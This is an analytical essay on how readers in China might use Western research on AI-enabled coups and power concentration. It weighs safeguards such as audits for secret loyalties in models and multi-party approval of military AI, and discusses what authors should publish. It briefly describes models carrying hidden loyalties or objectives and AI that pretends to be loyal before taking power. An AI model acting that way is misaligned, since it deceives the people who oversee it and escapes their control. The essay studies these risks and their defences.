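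Building more durable control is the use that matters most for lock-in. Besides replacing officials with AI, a reader could adopt the idea of permanent agreements enforced by machines. In a podcast interview in December 2025, Hadshar told Qureshi that several powers might use such agreements to divide resources permanently, though she was not sure this would be technically possible. The idea is less obvious than surveillance, and it would attract a government that wanted a permanent promise of foreign non-interference. The closest precedent for such borrowing is China's registry of algorithms, which may have turned a New York City tool for holding the government to account into one for supervising companies.

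Chinese analysts could also use this literature to judge Western intentions. In the interview with Gultasli, Davidson says that democracies should develop advanced AI before authoritarian states do, and that it would be very dangerous if China raced ahead. He also says that Western governments should prepare an agreement with China on slowing down, in which China might gain a larger role in governing powerful AI. He worries, too, that the United States could end up with almost sole control of the best systems. An analyst in Beijing could fairly report any of these three positions, but a memo that included only the first would suggest a plan for dominance. Gregory Allen found that Chinese government reports cited American think tanks on AI, which is a solid precedent for this use.

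Propaganda has the clearest precedent, since the *Global Times* used Amodei's words against him in September 2026. The literature on coups has plenty of quotable material. Davidson told AXRP that many commentators see checks and balances eroding in the United States. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future in which Americans still vote but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and shapes what voters believe. Writers at Fudan University already complain of "tech oligarchs", so the idea would be familiar to them. Hadshar's article also lists possible benefits of concentrated power, for example that a company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety and that a single dominant country would have no rivals to fight. She thinks there are other ways to manage these risks, but an official arguing for central control could quote the benefits and leave out her reply. Readers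 might, however, apply an account of unaccountable rule to their own government, which may be why editors treated Amodei's January essay so carefully.

Finally, these readers could become more cautious about handing power to AI at all. Davidson and colleagues point out that plotters might win with the help of AI that only pretended to be loyal, then lose everything to it. Hadshar thinks such fears could make power-seeking people less willing to use AI to gain power. The closest precedent is CAICT's citation of Geoffrey Hinton's fears in its 2024 report on safety tests. Such caution could reduce the risk of lock-in even if the reader cared only about his own position, because a ruler who distrusts AI and so keeps human officers also keeps people who can refuse an order.

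Judging intentions, propaganda and caution are the three uses with the best precedents. They need no advanced AI and would not directly make the party harder to remove. The precedents for the other two uses are weak. This is only somewhat reassuring, because propaganda is public, while a security ministry would keep its precautions secret.

### The safeguards from a ruler's side

Davidson and colleagues designed their safeguards for democracies, although they think many of the principles apply more widely. Some of the safeguards would work differently in a state whose ruler cannot lose an election.

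| Safeguard | How it could serve an entrenched ruler | How it could weaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Auditors could catch executives, officers or foreign agents who plant them | Only if independent auditors could also report loyalty to the ruler |
| Rules that AI must obey the law | AI would refuse to help plotters, and protesters where protest is illegal | AI might refuse the ruler's own illegal orders, if courts could say what was illegal |
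| Security that binds senior executives | Companies could not tamper with AI meant for the army | Only if the same controls applied to officials |
| Several suppliers of military AI | No single company could control the army | Slightly, since a ruler who wanted secret changes would have to involve more people |
| Access to the best AI for several parties | Rival officials could watch one another on his behalf | Legislators, courts and journalists would have the means to resist him |
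| No one person commands enough military AI for a coup | A ruling party would be safer from an ambitious general | The leader would lose sole command |

Audits are the clearest example of a safeguard that could be used against its original purpose. To find a planted loyalty, auditors need access to the model's training data and internals. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, teams that could see the training data discovered a hidden objective in a model, while a team that could only question the model did not. Companies in a democracy might refuse such access, citing secrecy. Chinese developers already have to sample their training data and submit to government security assessments, so once a reliable test for hidden loyalties existed, regulators there could add it fairly easily.

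Hadshar raised a further difficulty with Qureshi. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to disable its AI in case the government used it to seize power, and an audit would find and remove it. Audits would therefore make companies less dangerous but also less able to check the state. Secret switches controlled by executives are uncomfortable, but losing them would be a real loss in a country with few other checks on the state.

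The effect of a rule that AI must obey the law depends on who writes the law. Ryan and colleagues note that Chinese regulations forbid AI output that incites people to "subvert state power". An AI trained to follow Chinese law would refuse to help a general plan a coup, but might also refuse to help a citizen organise an opposition party. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. In China the alert would presumably go to the security services, which might define a coup broadly.

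Whether the remaining safeguards appeal to the party depends on whether one man or a group rules it. Davidson and colleagues suggest passing orders to military AI through several officials, or requiring approval from several senior people, perhaps with a veto for judges. China's courts answer to the party, so a judge's veto would mean little, but the Politburo could operate the rest of the scheme. Its members would then be safer from one another, and the party might last longer. Xi would lose power, so an official who feared one-man rule might find this the most interesting part of the report but not dare to recommend it.

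Davidson and colleagues hope that powerful people will support limits because nobody knows in advance who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is weak for a leader who already holds power, but stronger once he considers his successor. If he builds an army of obedient machines, it will pass to whoever takes office next, and that person may not respect his policies, allies or family. Davidson and colleagues cite George Washington, who gave up the presidency after two terms, as a sign that leaders sometimes accept limits to prevent later tyranny. Washington is a poor guide to a party with no tradition of giving up power, but a leader can fear his successor without believing in democracy.

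### What silence would cost

The protection gained elsewhere is hard to measure, partly because the work is new. In September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled concentration of power, worth $4 million. Manifund's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding page for Forethought, lists follow-up work planned for 2026 on coups, including policy proposals and technical plans for audits that look for secret loyalties. Nobody could have proposed those audits before someone described secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues also want their safeguards in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which leaves no time for long private discussion.

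If researchers stopped publishing on extreme concentration of power, the people who might resist it would be hurt more than the people who seek it. Hadshar expects power-seekers to hide what they are doing, and journalists, judges, legislators, auditors and ordinary engineers mostly rely on published work to recognise it. Hadshar also argues that almost everyone would lose from such concentration, which gives them a reason to cooperate, but only if they know about the danger.

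If methods for auditing models were not published, readers in China would lose them too. The scientists and officials who added the risk of losing control of AI to Chinese safety guidance could use these methods, as could an engineer at a Chinese company trying to identify something odd in a training run.

Law's essay on censorship is a useful comparison because he publishes a weakness in his opponents' system. He explains that Chinese censorship software struggles with coded language, and advises dissidents to write plainly on Western platforms so that the state can't collect their puns and euphemisms as training data. Censors could read this too, but dissidents probably learn more from it. Censors already see their software fail every day, and the obvious repair, adding foreign posts to the training data, did not make up for the shortage of data in the academic simulations that Law cites.

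The balance is less favourable for an account of new methods of control, because a ruler who has not yet adopted them can learn from it. On the evidence available, the fourth premise fails for most of this literature, since its general argument is already public and defences take time to develop. The premise could hold for detailed instructions on planting a hidden loyalty that survives testing. These would be very useful to a company executive with bad intentions, and legislators can see why audits are necessary without them.

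### What authors can choose

Authors therefore have to decide how much operational detail to include. The coup report says that an executive could have AI insert a hidden loyalty and explains why outsiders might miss it, but doesn't explain how to train such a model. This seems about right for a public document. Leaving out such detail is harder in technical research, since people who study detection often have to build a deceptive model first to test whether anyone can catch it. They could publish the result and the detection method, and share the rest only with auditors. Davidson and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies, which would give full information to several trusted parties and publish redacted versions.

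An incumbent could make good use of several of the defences in the coup report, so authors who follow Hadshar's advice to concentrate on defences should ask whom each one protects, and from whom. If a defence protects a government from its companies, citizens need a matching protection from the government. Authors who discuss audits, for example, could also say who audits the state's own systems.

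The layout of a paper matters because Chinese officials are likely to see an abstract or a short memo rather than the whole paper, and Chinese editors cut what they consider risky. The coup report's abstract mostly describes the three dangers and mentions safeguards only in its last two sentences, which a summariser could easily drop. Authors could put each safeguard in the same sentence as the danger it addresses. They could also commission their own complete Chinese translation for readers to compare with the trimmed versions, although Chinese platforms would not have to carry it.

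Wording is a harder choice. Hadshar suggests saying "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and milder language would probably also help a text get through Chinese editing. But Western officials may pay more attention to an author who presents China as the threat, though each such passage gives Chinese state media something to quote. An author who writes that AI could entrench any government, and uses examples from several countries, sounds somewhat less urgent in Washington but gives the *Global Times* less to quote.

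The largest gap is in the literature itself. Davidson and colleagues describe in full how someone could take and keep power, but they designed their safeguards for democracies, so a Chinese reader gets much less advice on how a one-party state might prevent it. Researchers could fill that gap by studying which limits on military AI a party leadership might accept, such as joint approval of orders or a ban on systems under one person's control. Some of these limits might also make the party's rule more secure, and researchers would have to decide whether preventing one-man control was worth that.
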